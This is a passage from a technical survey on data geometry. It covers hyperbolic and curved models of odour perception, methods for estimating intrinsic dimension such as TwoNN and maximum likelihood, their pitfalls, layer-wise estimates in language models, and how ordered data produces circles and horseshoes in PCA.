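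These distances suit branching data. On a tree, the path between two twigs goes back through the branch where they meet. Similarly, if two points are drawn 0.99 from the centre in directions at right angles, the shortest route between them is 9.9 units, only 7% shorter than the detour through the centre. On a flat plane, it would be 29% shorter. The number of twigs on a tree also grows exponentially if every branch splits in two at each level, reaching 1,024 after ten levels and about a million after twenty. A flat map soon runs out of room for them, but the circumference of a hyperbolic circle grows exponentially too.

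Yuansheng Zhou, Brian Smith and Tatyana Sharpee proposed in 2018 that smells have this geometry. *Hyperbolic geometry in biological systems* (Zhou, 2021) reprints their study. Living things produce odorous molecules through branching chains of reactions, so the researchers expected the combinations of molecules found in nature to have a tree-like structure. They found hyperbolic geometry in measurements from strawberries, tomatoes, blueberries and mouse urine, then tested for it in human descriptions of 127 odorants from the Atlas.

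They detect a geometry using only the order of the distances between odorants. They link the closest pair, then the next closest, and so on, and count the loops and hollow cavities in the network as it grows. A plot of these counts against the share of linked pairs is called a Betti curve. They drew 300 samples of 127 random points from each candidate space and compared the areas under the resulting curves. They chose the radius of each hyperbolic space to match the loops in the odour data, then checked whether the same radius matched the cavities.

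A three-dimensional hyperbolic space fitted best, and hyperbolic spaces with nine or more dimensions fitted poorly. No flat space of any dimension matched the Betti curve for loops. But the flat spaces tested were cubes with points spread evenly through them, whereas the odorants gather in one half of the best hyperbolic map. Uneven sampling alone can change a Betti curve. The researchers partly addressed this by placing the odorants in each space with non-metric MDS and computing new curves from their positions. The hyperbolic map reproduced the curves for both loops and cavities, while a three-dimensional flat map did not match the curve for loops. This test does not exclude an uneven arrangement in a flat space with more than three dimensions.

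The advantage of hyperbolic space is also slight by other measures. Distances on the three-dimensional hyperbolic map correlate with the distances between profiles at 0.83, compared with 0.80 for the flat map. The fitted radius for the human data is only 1.6, and a circle of that radius has a circumference about 1.5 times as long as it would in flat space. For the fruit and urine data, the radius is 7 and the circumference is nearly 80 times as long.

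Stier, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *ALBATROSS* that matching Betti curves are not enough to establish a geometry. They also ask for a theoretical reason to expect it and some practical advantage in explanation or prediction. In their analysis of strawberry odours, a flat map represented the data slightly better than a hyperbolic one. But they found directions for three of four human ratings on the hyperbolic map, and for only one (overall liking) on the flat map.

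When Stier and colleagues applied the test to recordings from 392 regions of the human brain, 353 regions were consistent with hyperbolic geometry and 166 with flat geometry. Only 39 were consistent with neither, so all 166 must have been consistent with both. A hyperbolic space with a small radius is nearly flat, so it may also fit flat data. A reviewer of *Low-dimensional olfactory signatures of fruit ripening and fermentation*, which places fruit odours in hyperbolic space, similarly objected that a flat map with an R² of 0.797 was already very good.

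### A two-dimensional hyperbolic map

Medbouhi and colleagues used metric MDS to map two newer datasets onto the Poincaré disk described above. The first contains 480 rating profiles from three people, who each rated 160 odorants on the same 15 scales. The second contains 4,983 molecules, each with yes-or-no labels for 138 odour words. Distances on the map correlated with the original distances at 0.82 for the ratings and 0.69 for the labels.

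The researchers then looked for a meaning in the radius, the distance from the centre of the disk. They calculated the entropy of each profile,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where the pₖ are the descriptors' shares of the profile, which add up to 1. Entropy is high when the shares are nearly equal and low when one or two descriptors dominate. For the ratings, it correlated with the radius at −0.77, so diffuse profiles lay near the centre and concentrated ones near the edge. The correlation was still −0.74 when the researchers removed the intensity scale and made the map again. Single qualities corresponded to directions across the disk instead, most clearly "sweet", "musky", "fruity" and pleasantness.

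For the labelled molecules, the correlation was positive (0.87) because entropy was defined differently. Each of a molecule's K labels received an equal share, so the entropy was log K, which measures only how many labels the molecule has. When the researchers computed entropy after re-expressing the labels in uncorrelated coordinates, the correlation became −0.88.

Some of this pattern probably follows from how the distances are calculated. Two molecules with one label each and none in common are √2 (about 1.4) units apart, while two with nine labels each, three of them shared, are √12 (about 3.5) units apart. Molecules with many labels are therefore far from most others, and any MDS map, flat or hyperbolic, will tend to push them outwards. Medbouhi and colleagues tested the correlations by shuffling the entropy values over a fixed map, which shows that the correlations are not due to chance.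 They did not make a flat map for comparison, so the correlations are not evidence that hyperbolic space describes smell better than flat space.

They also warn that choosing two dimensions is not an estimate of the intrinsic dimension of odour perception. For example, ten points that are all equally far from one another need nine dimensions in flat space, but a hyperbolic plane can nearly reproduce their distances. If the points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 10, neighbours are 17.7 units apart and opposite points are 20 apart. On a flat plane, those distances would be 6.2 and 20.

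The example applies directly to the ten categories of Castro and colleagues, whose basic profiles are nearly at right angles to one another. Ten separate groups of smells and a finely branching continuum would both fit well on a two-dimensional hyperbolic map, so a good fit does not show which of the two describes the data.

### Telling a smooth surface from clusters

Koulakov and colleagues hold that odorants densely sample a curved surface, whereas Castro and colleagues hold that they fall into groups. The two descriptions make different predictions about the regions between groups. If the surface is continuous, these regions should contain odorants, at least in a large and varied sample. The 144 odorants are too few to settle this, and existing analyses disagree even about how they are distributed along the main axis. The odorants gather near its two ends in the quadratic fit but form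 a continuum in the two-part NMF.

Empty regions could also result from the choice of odorants. Zhou and co-workers suggest that the empty half of their map may contain smells that nobody has yet tested. A larger sample of the same kinds of substance would leave the same gaps, so researchers would have to choose new odorants that they expect to fall between the groups.

Larger collections exist, but most use yes-or-no labels. For example, Kumar, Kaur and colleagues (2015) combined several open databases in *Understanding the Odour Spaces* to look for classes of descriptors and clusters of molecules. Yes-or-no labels are poorly suited to the question because any two different profiles differ by at least one whole label, so even a continuous range of smells would look broken up.

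On the disk of Medbouhi and colleagues, floral, meaty and ethereal molecules occupy separate regions. But each outline encloses only the densest 5% of the estimated distribution for its word, so the spaces between the outlines need not be empty. The researchers treat these regions as qualitative illustrations, not as tests of whether the categories are separate.

A more direct experiment is to change one odour into another in small steps by mixing two substances in varying proportions. If smells form categories, the response should stay nearly constant for several steps and then jump. Castro and colleagues cite recordings from the olfactory bulb, the first relay for smell in the brain, in which activity changed abruptly during such a series in zebrafish but smoothly in rats.

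With human ratings, the experiment would need separate results for each person. If every panellist switched suddenly from "fruity" to "burnt", but each at a different mixing proportion, the share choosing "fruity" would fall gradually, and the averaged profiles would trace a smooth curve that no individual experienced. The Atlas percentages could not reveal such switches even if they covered the missing mixtures.

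Both descriptions could also be right, each at a different stage of perception. Cook and Cleland (2022), in *A Geometric Framework for Odor Representation*, model the possible inputs to the olfactory system as a smooth manifold on which experience builds a hierarchy of odour categories. If learning works this way, people with different experience of the same substances should place category boundaries differently, and training should be able to shift the point at which a gradually changing mixture begins to smell like something else.

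## How the number of dimensions is estimated, and why estimates disagree

In the quadratic fit and in multidimensional scaling, the analyst chooses a number of dimensions and then checks how well the result matches the data. Other methods estimate the number from principal components or from the distances between neighbouring points, and these methods can produce very different results for the same data.

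### Counting principal components

PCA returns as many components as the data allow, so the analyst needs a rule for how many to keep. One rule is to compare the data with shuffled copies. The analyst shuffles each column of the table separately, which keeps the values for each descriptor but destroys the correlations between descriptors, and then runs PCA again. Repeating this many times shows how much variance each component accounts for by chance, and the analyst keeps only the components of the real data that account for more.

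In a table of independent random numbers with 144 rows and 146 columns, the first component would account for almost 3% of the variance by chance, about four times its share if all components accounted for equal amounts.

This method estimates the dimension of the linear span rather than the intrinsic dimension. A circle gives a count of two, although its intrinsic dimension is one, and a quadratic surface with two coordinates can give five. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, object similarly to counting the components whose variance exceeds a fixed threshold. The count fails for curved manifolds when applied to a whole dataset, and it depends heavily on the choice of neighbourhoods and threshold when applied within small neighbourhoods.

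### Counting neighbours within a radius

If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a plane the number rises fourfold, and in six dimensions 64-fold. In general,

N(r) ∝ r^d

where N(r) is the number of neighbours within radius r and d is the dimension. The correlation dimension applies this rule to all pairs of points. If C(r) is the share of pairs closer together than r, then

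d ≈ (log C(r₂) − log C(r₁)) / (log r₂ − log r₁)

For example, if 1% of pairs are within 1 unit of each other and 4% are within 2 units, the estimate is log 4 / log 2 = 2.

The estimated dimension can depend on which radii the analyst compares. Levina and Bickel tried several methods on 481 video frames of a rotating hand. The correlation dimension was 19.7 over short distances and 3.9 over longer ones, while two other methods gave 2.5 and 3.1. A hand that turns along a single path has an intrinsic dimension of 1, so all four estimates are too high. Levina and Bickel consider a value around 3 reasonable because front, back and profile views seem to be enough to represent the different poses, but the number of basic views relates to the linear span rather than the intrinsic dimension.

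### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced the TwoNN estimator in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, it uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

Suppose the points have an even density out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within half this radius is the smaller ball's share of the volume, (1/2)^d. For any x of at least 1,

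P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

The ratio of a point's distance from its second-nearest neighbour to its distance from its nearest exceeds 2 for half of all points on a line, a quarter on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. In many dimensions, the two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. The ratio doesn't depend on how densely the points are packed, because packing them closer together shrinks both distances by the same factor.

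Facco and colleagues estimate d by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the ratios and their ranks. A maximum-likelihood version, which chooses the d that makes the observed ratios most probable, is simpler to calculate:

d = n / Σ ln μᵢ

where n is the number of points. Take five points on a line, at positions 0, 1, 4, 6 and 12:

| Position | r₁ | r₂ | μ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
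| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 2.50 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | 1.33 | 0.29 |

The logarithms add up to about 4.1, so the estimate is 5/4.1, or about 1.2. Moving the points off the line, alternately 2 units up and 2 units down, reduces the sum to 0.55 and raises the estimate to 9.1, although all five points still lie in a plane. The estimate rises because the shifts make each point's two nearest neighbours almost equally distant from it, as they would be in a space of many dimensions.

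Even without such shifts, five points are far too few. If the ratios were independent, the standard error would be about d/√n, or 45% of the true dimension for five points and 8% for 144.

### Using more neighbours

The estimator of Levina and Bickel uses the k nearest neighbours of each point x:

d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1

Here Tⱼ is the distance from x to its j-th neighbour. With k = 2, the formula reduces to 1/ln μ for a single point. Levina and Bickel average the results over all points and over values of k from 10 to 20. MacKay and Ghahramani later argued for averaging the inverses of the local estimates and then inverting the result. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) describes this change as a significant improvement when k is small.

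A larger k reduces random error, but it requires the density to be even and the manifold to be nearly flat over a larger region. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) shows the effect with 1,000 points on a five-dimensional sphere. As the neighbourhoods grew, the maximum-likelihood estimate fell, while the estimate from PCA within each neighbourhood rose. The estimate from CA-PCA, which approximates each neighbourhood with a quadratic surface instead of a flat one, remained stable. Koulakov and colleagues made the same kind of correction for curvature, but for all the odours at once.

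*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extended TwoNN to more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th. The resulting estimator, Gride, is less sensitive to noise than TwoNN and can show how the estimate changes with scale. Researchers now often use Gride on language models.

### Noise, curvature and uneven density

Noise usually adds small variations in many directions, and its effect on the estimate depends on how far apart the points are. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With random subsets of about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave the correct answer of 2. With more points, the estimate rose because nearest neighbours were so close that noise accounted for most of the distance between them.

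Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on subsets of different sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant. For images of handwritten 2s, they found this range between 300 and 500 images, where the estimate was 13.4 dimensions. The estimate from all 1,032 images was higher.

The error can be very large. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a test with 500 points on spheres of known dimension in a 32-dimensional space, with noise of 0.05. For a circle, which has one dimension, TwoNN gave an estimate of 18.7. If the circle had a radius of 1 and the noise affected every coordinate equally, the noise would have moved each point by about 0.28, over 20 times the average spacing between points along the circle. Because of this test, the paper treats all its measurements of intrinsic dimension as unreliable.

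Curvature matters most when neighbourhoods are large. On a sheet rolled like a Swiss roll, a large ball around a point also contains points from the next turn of the roll, which are close in a straight line but far along the sheet. TwoNN largely avoids this problem, and estimated 2.01 dimensions from 2,500 points on such a sheet.

It also tolerates gradual changes in density, but outliers can distort it. Facco and colleagues tested it on a 20-dimensional cloud with a few very distant points. The estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%, so they made dropping those ratios a standard step. Uneven density affects the correlation dimension more directly, because the correlation dimension depends on both the shape and how the points are distributed over it.

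### How many points an estimate needs

A grid with ten points along each axis has 10^d points in d dimensions, which is 100 in two dimensions, a million in six and ten billion in ten. Spread over a six-dimensional grid, the 144 odorants in the Atlas would give only 2.3 points per axis.

With so few points, even nearest neighbours are far apart when there are many dimensions. If 144 points were spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour would be about 0.05 in two dimensions, 0.33 in six and 0.55 in ten. An estimator that assumes even density and little curvature between neighbours would then be assuming both across a large part of the space.

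A small sample also limits how high an estimate of the correlation dimension can be. With 144 odours, there are 10,296 pairs. Over a tenfold range of radii, the estimate is highest when all the pairs lie within the largest radius and only one lies within the smallest, which gives a slope of log 10,296 / log 10, or about 4.

TwoNN has no such ceiling and often works well with small samples, but *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator underestimate the dimension by more as the true dimension rises. Sparse sampling thus tends to lower the estimate while noise raises it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

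The figures of two and up to ten dimensions for odour come from how much of the variance curved surfaces explain when fitted to the data, not from these estimators. In *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space*, Giaffar, Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) infer from such fits that fewer than ten properties of an odorant matter to human smell.

### A trillion odours

Sometimes a calculation assumes a number of dimensions, and the result reflects that assumption. *Humans can discriminate more than 1 trillion olfactory stimuli* (Bushdid and colleagues, 2014) is an influential example. Bushdid and colleagues mixed 10, 20 or 30 odorants from a set of 128 and gave volunteers three vials, two with the same mixture and one with a different mixture. The volunteers had to pick the odd one out, and found this easier when the mixtures shared fewer ingredients.

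The researchers defined a critical distance D as the number of differing ingredients at which people could tell half of the pairs apart. They then calculated how many mixtures would fit into the space of all mixtures at this spacing:

S = C(128, N) / Σ C(N, R) · C(128 − N, R), with R running from 0 to D/2

Here N is the number of ingredients in each mixture, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts all possible mixtures, about 10²⁹ when N is 30. The denominator counts those that differ from a given mixture by at most D/2 ingredients. The result was over a trillion.

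*On the dimensionality of odor space* (Meister, 2015) tested the method on systems for which the number of distinguishable stimuli is already known. One was an imaginary microbe that adds 1 for each attractive ingredient in an odour, subtracts 1 for each repellent one, and responds in one of three ways depending on the total. The microbe can distinguish at most three odours, but the method estimates about 9 × 10¹¹. For a simulation of human colour vision with about a million distinguishable colours, the method estimates more than 10²⁷.

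Meister also simulated the original experiment with a one-dimensional model of smell. Each odorant has a position on a circle, a mixture takes the average direction of its ingredients, and random noise blurs the result. With a suitable amount of noise, the model reproduced the human data well, although it can distinguish at most ten odours. The simulation shows that the data are consistent with any number of distinguishable odours from ten to a trillion, and Meister does not suggest that people can distinguish only ten.

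The experiment measured how different two mixtures must be for people to tell them apart. The calculation also assumes that mixtures far apart in the space all smell different from one another. But distant mixtures could smell the same even if neighbouring ones differ, just as three colours are enough to paint any number of pennies packed together on a table so that no two touching pennies match. Smells would be different throughout the space only if perception varied independently along all 128 ingredient directions, so the calculation assumes a very high dimension from the start.

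The 50% criterion weakens the result further, because it requires a mixture to differ from only half of its neighbours, and two alternating smells could meet that requirement.

Meister proposes measuring the dimension of smell around a single mixture instead. An experimenter would change the ingredients slightly and measure how easily people notice, using the formula

d = xᵀSx

where d is now the ease of telling the mixtures apart, x lists the changes in the ingredients and S is a table of sensitivities. If only a few combinations of ingredients have a large effect, the perceptual space has few dimensions at that point. For 20 odorants, S has 210 unknown entries, so the experiment would need measurements in 210 directions. That is difficult but possible, unlike filling a 20-dimensional space with samples.

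### Estimates across the layers of language models

For activations, researchers usually calculate one estimate per layer. Mabrok (2026) did this for six models in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*. The models had 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each estimate used about 1,800 activations from Wikipedia text. In all six models, the estimate rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell, a pattern Mabrok calls an hourglass profile.

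| Model | Ambient dimension | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, maximum likelihood | Final layer, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |

The TwoNN peaks are similar across models, at 1% to 3% of the ambient dimension. But 1,800 points in 20 dimensions amount to fewer than 1.5 per axis, so the true values could be considerably higher. The similarity may partly be due to every model processing the same kind of text, with about the same number of samples.

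Mabrok also estimated curvature by fitting a flat subspace to each activation's neighbours and measuring the share of variance outside it. This share was about 10⁻⁵ and changed little from layer to layer. Another measure, of how far the tangent plane turns between neighbouring points, stayed bounded. Mabrok regards these results as support for a smooth manifold. But k neighbours never span more than k dimensions around their mean, so a subspace with nearly k dimensions would capture almost all their variance, whatever the shape. Neighbours in such a sparse sample are also too far apart to reveal fine bends or corners.

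The peak in the middle layers also appears in larger models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports it for models with more than 3,500 ambient dimensions, using TwoNN on samples of 10,000 text sequences. The OLMo, Pythia and Qwen model families had another peak in the late layers.

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that the choice of words can change the estimated number of dimensions. They used eight models with up to 12 billion parameters and always took the activation at the last word of a text. Activations of the same word tend to cluster together. If each word occurs m times in the sample and the estimator uses the k-th nearest neighbour, the estimate mostly reflects how one word's activations vary with context when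 k is below m. With a larger k, the neighbours include other words, and the estimate begins to reflect how the whole vocabulary is arranged. With 10,000 samples, this shift should begin when there are 10,000/k different words, and it did in every model.

This explains why, with k = 128, nouns misleadingly seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. The sample contained more than 2,600 nouns, with about four examples of each, but only about 43 prepositions, with over 230 examples of each. The noun estimate therefore compared different words, while the preposition estimate mostly compared uses of the same word. When Osman and colleagues took 25 words of each kind and 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. They also saw a sharp late peak at the transition between these two regimes, which they attribute to the method. The peak in the middle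 layers, however, appeared in both regimes.

### Whether the rise reflects more dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rise in estimated dimension towards the middle layers cannot be a rise in intrinsic dimension. Their proof concerns Lipschitz maps, which multiply the distance between two points by no more than a fixed factor. Such a map can lower the dimension of a set of points, for example by flattening a surface into a curve, but cannot raise it. Most network layers are Lipschitz maps, at least for inputs of limited size, so their output cannot have a higher dimension than their input.

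This argument is strong for image networks, where the researchers analysed the representation of the whole image. It is incomplete for language models, because the estimates use only the activation at the last position, while each layer also draws on earlier positions. For example, if 10,000 texts all end in "bank", their last-position activations start at the same point, and later layers spread them into a cloud. The dimension at the last position can therefore rise even though the dimension of the complete input does not.

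Schulte and Rügamer add that the true dimension of a language model's representations is zero. Texts consist of separate tokens, so the possible activations form a countable set of separate points, which has dimension zero by the usual mathematical definitions. An estimate above zero therefore describes how the points are arranged at a particular scale.

Their measurements also suggest why this pattern occurs. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, activations move apart in the early layers, and the distances to near and more distant neighbours grow by similar amounts, so the ratios between these distances approach 1 and the estimates rise, as they did for the five points above. The estimates closely follow the entropy of the variance across directions, which is high when many directions have similar shares of it. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the profiles reflect this spread of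 variance.

A different measure may produce a different profile. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, derives a dimension from the variances of a Gaussian cloud of points. This dimension decreases through the layers of BERT-base and a small distilled DeepSeek model.

### One number for many concepts

The estimated number of dimensions depends on the texts as well as the model. For example, a set of texts might vary independently in month, quantity and tone, where the month traces a circle in activation space, the quantity a curve, and the tone a straight line. If the model adds these parts together in separate directions, the activations form a three-dimensional shape. If the experimenter keeps the quantity and tone fixed, only the circle remains, which is one-dimensional.

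Ordinary texts do not all vary in the same ways, so the dimension may differ between regions of activation space. This is one reason statistical tests can reject the hypothesis that the points lie on a manifold. A single estimate then combines different local dimensions, and the result depends on the method. If half the points lie on a line and half in a separate nine-dimensional region, the TwoNN formula gives 2/(1 + 1/9), or 1.8, under ideal conditions. The ordinary average of the local dimensions is 5, and the standard mathematical definition for the combined set gives 9, the larger of the two local dimensions.

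An estimate of 20 dimensions for a layer's activations could come from one 20-dimensional surface or from a mixture of regions, some with fewer dimensions and some with more. It does not mean that the model represents 20 concepts, or that a quadratic surface with 20 coordinates would fit the activations.

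## Where the curvature comes from

Similar curves appear in odour ratings, in language models and in unrelated data such as votes in the US Congress. Much of the resemblance has a mathematical explanation. When items have a natural order, and the distance between two items' vectors depends only on how far apart the items are in that order, the principal components are usually waves. Two of these waves plotted against each other form a circle, a parabola or a similar curve.

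### Waves on a ring

Suppose that items are evenly spaced around a ring, and that the vectors of any two items g steps apart, in either direction, have the dot product C(g). PCA can work from the table of these dot products. It finds lists of scores, one score per item, such that multiplying the table by a list gives the same list times a number λ. The scores are the items' positions along one component, up to a scale factor, and λ measures how much variance the component accounts for.

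Take the wave cos(θi) as the list, where i numbers the items and the angle θ per step makes the wave fit the ring a whole number of times. The product for item i is

Σ C(g) cos(θ(i + g)) = cos(θi) Σ C(g) cos(θg) − sin(θi) Σ C(g) sin(θg)

with each sum running over all steps g. The last sum is zero because steps forwards and backwards cancel. What remains is the original wave times λ = Σ C(g) cos(θg). The wave is therefore a component whatever the form of C. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same λ, so the two appear as a pair, and together they draw a circle.

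For example, suppose twelve seasonal words are each used in six consecutive months, with one word's season starting in each month. Twelve numbers describe each month, with 1 for each word in season and 0 for the others. Neighbouring months share five words, months two apart share four, and months half a year apart share none. For one cycle a year, the formula gives λ = 14.9 each for the cosine and the sine. The total after centring is 36, so the circle they form accounts for 83% of the variance. December is at (1.58, 0) on this circle, January at (1.37, 0.79), March at (0, 1.58) and June at (−1.58, 0).

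The other 17% comes from waves with three and five cycles a year, which make the loop ripple in and out of the plane of the circle. These ripples account for much of the distance between neighbouring months. January and February are 1.41 units apart in the full space but only 0.82 apart on the circle.

### Ordered years and the parabola

Years do not wrap around. Suppose that one new word enters the language each year and stays in use:

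| Year | Words in use | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| 1902 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 1903 | 1 1 0 0 0 | 0.29 | −0.50 |
| 1904 | 1 1 1 0 0 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| 1905 | 1 1 1 1 0 | −0.79 | 0.00 |
| 1906 | 1 1 1 1 1 | −1.08 | 0.50 |

The squared distance between two years is the number of years between them. For such a table, the scores f of a component obey

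f(i − 1) + f(i + 1) − 2f(i) = −f(i)/λ

where the missing neighbour at each end counts as a copy of the end year. Cosine waves satisfy this rule. If t rises from 15° in 1901 to 165° in 1906 in steps of 30°, the first component is proportional to cos(t), the second to cos(2t), and so on. Since cos(2t) = 2cos²(t) − 1, the second is a quadratic function of the first, and the years lie on a parabola. The two components account for 64% and 17% of the variance.

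The years lie on a curve because the distance between their vectors grows more slowly than the time between them. The vectors for 1901 and 1906 are only √5, or about 2.2, times as far apart as those for neighbouring years, although the gap in time is five times as long. If distance were proportional to time, the years would lie on a straight line and there would be no second component. So when distance depends only on the gap between items, items on a ring must form a curve, but items on a line do so only if distance also grows more slowly than the gap.

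In the table, each year adds a step at right angles to all earlier steps. A random walk in a space with very many dimensions does nearly the same, because random directions there are almost perpendicular. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that the components of a long walk of this kind are also cosine waves. The k-th component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. Walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. A smooth curve that accounts for most of the variance can therefore come from a process with no structure except its order in time.

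A quadratic surface can fit such a walk closely even though the items differ only in their place in the sequence. With one coordinate, cos(t), the quadratic formula reproduces the walk's first two components exactly. With two coordinates, cos(t) and cos(3t), the squares and the product also supply cos(2t), cos(4t) and cos(6t), and the surface accounts for at least 88% of the variance.

### The horseshoe effect

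Statisticians have long called this curving the horseshoe effect, or the Guttman effect in psychology. *LMdist*, a paper on measuring differences between ecological communities, distinguishes the milder arch from the full horseshoe, whose ends turn towards each other.

In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), Diaconis, Goel and Holmes analysed how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted in 669 roll calls in 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often they voted differently, then compressed the larger distances and applied multidimensional scaling. The first component separated the parties, and the members of each party formed a horseshoe.

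To explain the shape, they assumed that members are evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 1 and that similarity falls exponentially with distance. For a single group, the first two components are then approximately sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), where x is a member's position. The sine peaks shortly before the end of the line and then falls slightly, so the tips of the curve turn inwards. Unlike in the table of years, the second component is not exactly a quadratic function of the first, but the curve still shows the members' order.

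That order mostly agreed with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobbying group, gave the members. In one exception, two Republicans each voted the liberal way on 3 of the group's 20 chosen votes, but never on the same ones, and they were far apart on the horseshoe, at ranks 248 and 373. A member's position on the curve therefore reflected their pattern of votes, which is not quite the same as political ideology.

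In ecology, Morton, Toran and colleagues (2017), in *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses*, traced the bend to saturation, meaning that a distance stops growing once two samples have nothing in common. They built a table in which each sample contains ten species and the next sample swaps one of them for a new one. A sample ten steps away is then as distant as one twenty steps away, and PCA gives a horseshoe. The researchers found the same kind of saturation in soils of increasing pH and in bacteria on decomposing mice. A new distance that keeps growing along the gradient removed the horseshoes. (It needs the order of the samples beforehand, so it cannot discover an unknown gradient.)

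*Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* treats the horseshoe as a product of such distance measures rather than a real effect. Morton and colleagues object to calling it an artefact of dimensionality reduction, because the samples do not lie on a straight line in the original space either. They are right about PCA, which projects points onto a flat subspace and so cannot bend a straight line. Multidimensional scaling, however, can bend one if the analyst first compresses the large distances.

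The same mathematics appears in other fields. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, relates principal components to Fourier waves in physical systems whose rules are the same at every point of a grid. According to Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, genetic similarity that declines with distance creates periodic patterns on maps, which researchers can mistake for traces of migration. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, similarly warn that in brain recordings, very different datasets can have similar components if the signals are smooth.

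### Word statistics and the calendar

Language has this kind of regularity too. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measured how often pairs of words occur near each other in English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words of text and a vocabulary of 25,000. For words i and j they calculated

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

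where Pᵢⱼ is the frequency of the pair and PᵢPⱼ is the frequency expected by chance. M is 0 for a pair that occurs as often as chance predicts and 0.67 for one that occurs twice as often. Simple word embedding methods such as word2vec learn, to a good approximation, the leading components of the table of these values.

For a pair of months or a pair of years, M depends mainly on the time between them, not on which months or years they are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both words along the calendar by the same amount leaves M unchanged. In both cases, M falls roughly exponentially as the time between the words increases, apart from a constant offset for years.

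They derived the shapes of the embeddings from an exponential decline in M. Months form a closed loop made of waves with one, two, three or more cycles a year, and years form an open curve. In both, the variance of a wave with frequency k is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²), where σ is larger when M declines more slowly. Slow waves therefore dominate the first components, and faster ones appear as ripples. For an open curve with σ = 2, the equations give the same two frequencies that Diaconis and colleagues found for politicians in Congress, after allowing for a line twice as long.

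Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. The loop for months and the rippled curve for years appeared in both. In the word embeddings, the theory predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so it is plausible but unproven that the curves in Gemma have the same origin.

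Some departures from the predicted curves have identifiable causes. "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when they calculated the components. Gemma places it correctly when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail. Gemma also gives similar activations to 1735, 1835 and 1935, because it processes years digit by digit.

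The circle does not depend on months occurring together. The paper's abstract describes removing all sentences that contain two months, but the experiment itself changed the table of word statistics. Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months, as if months occurred together only by chance, and left the rest of the table alone. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order. (Deleting whole sentences would be a slightly different intervention, since it would also remove some of the links between months and other words.)

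The order of the months survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten such words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Because the λ values of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, changing only 12 × 12 entries hardly moves the leading components. If the embeddings had as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, they would reproduce the altered entries and the circle would disappear.

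### Distances along the curve

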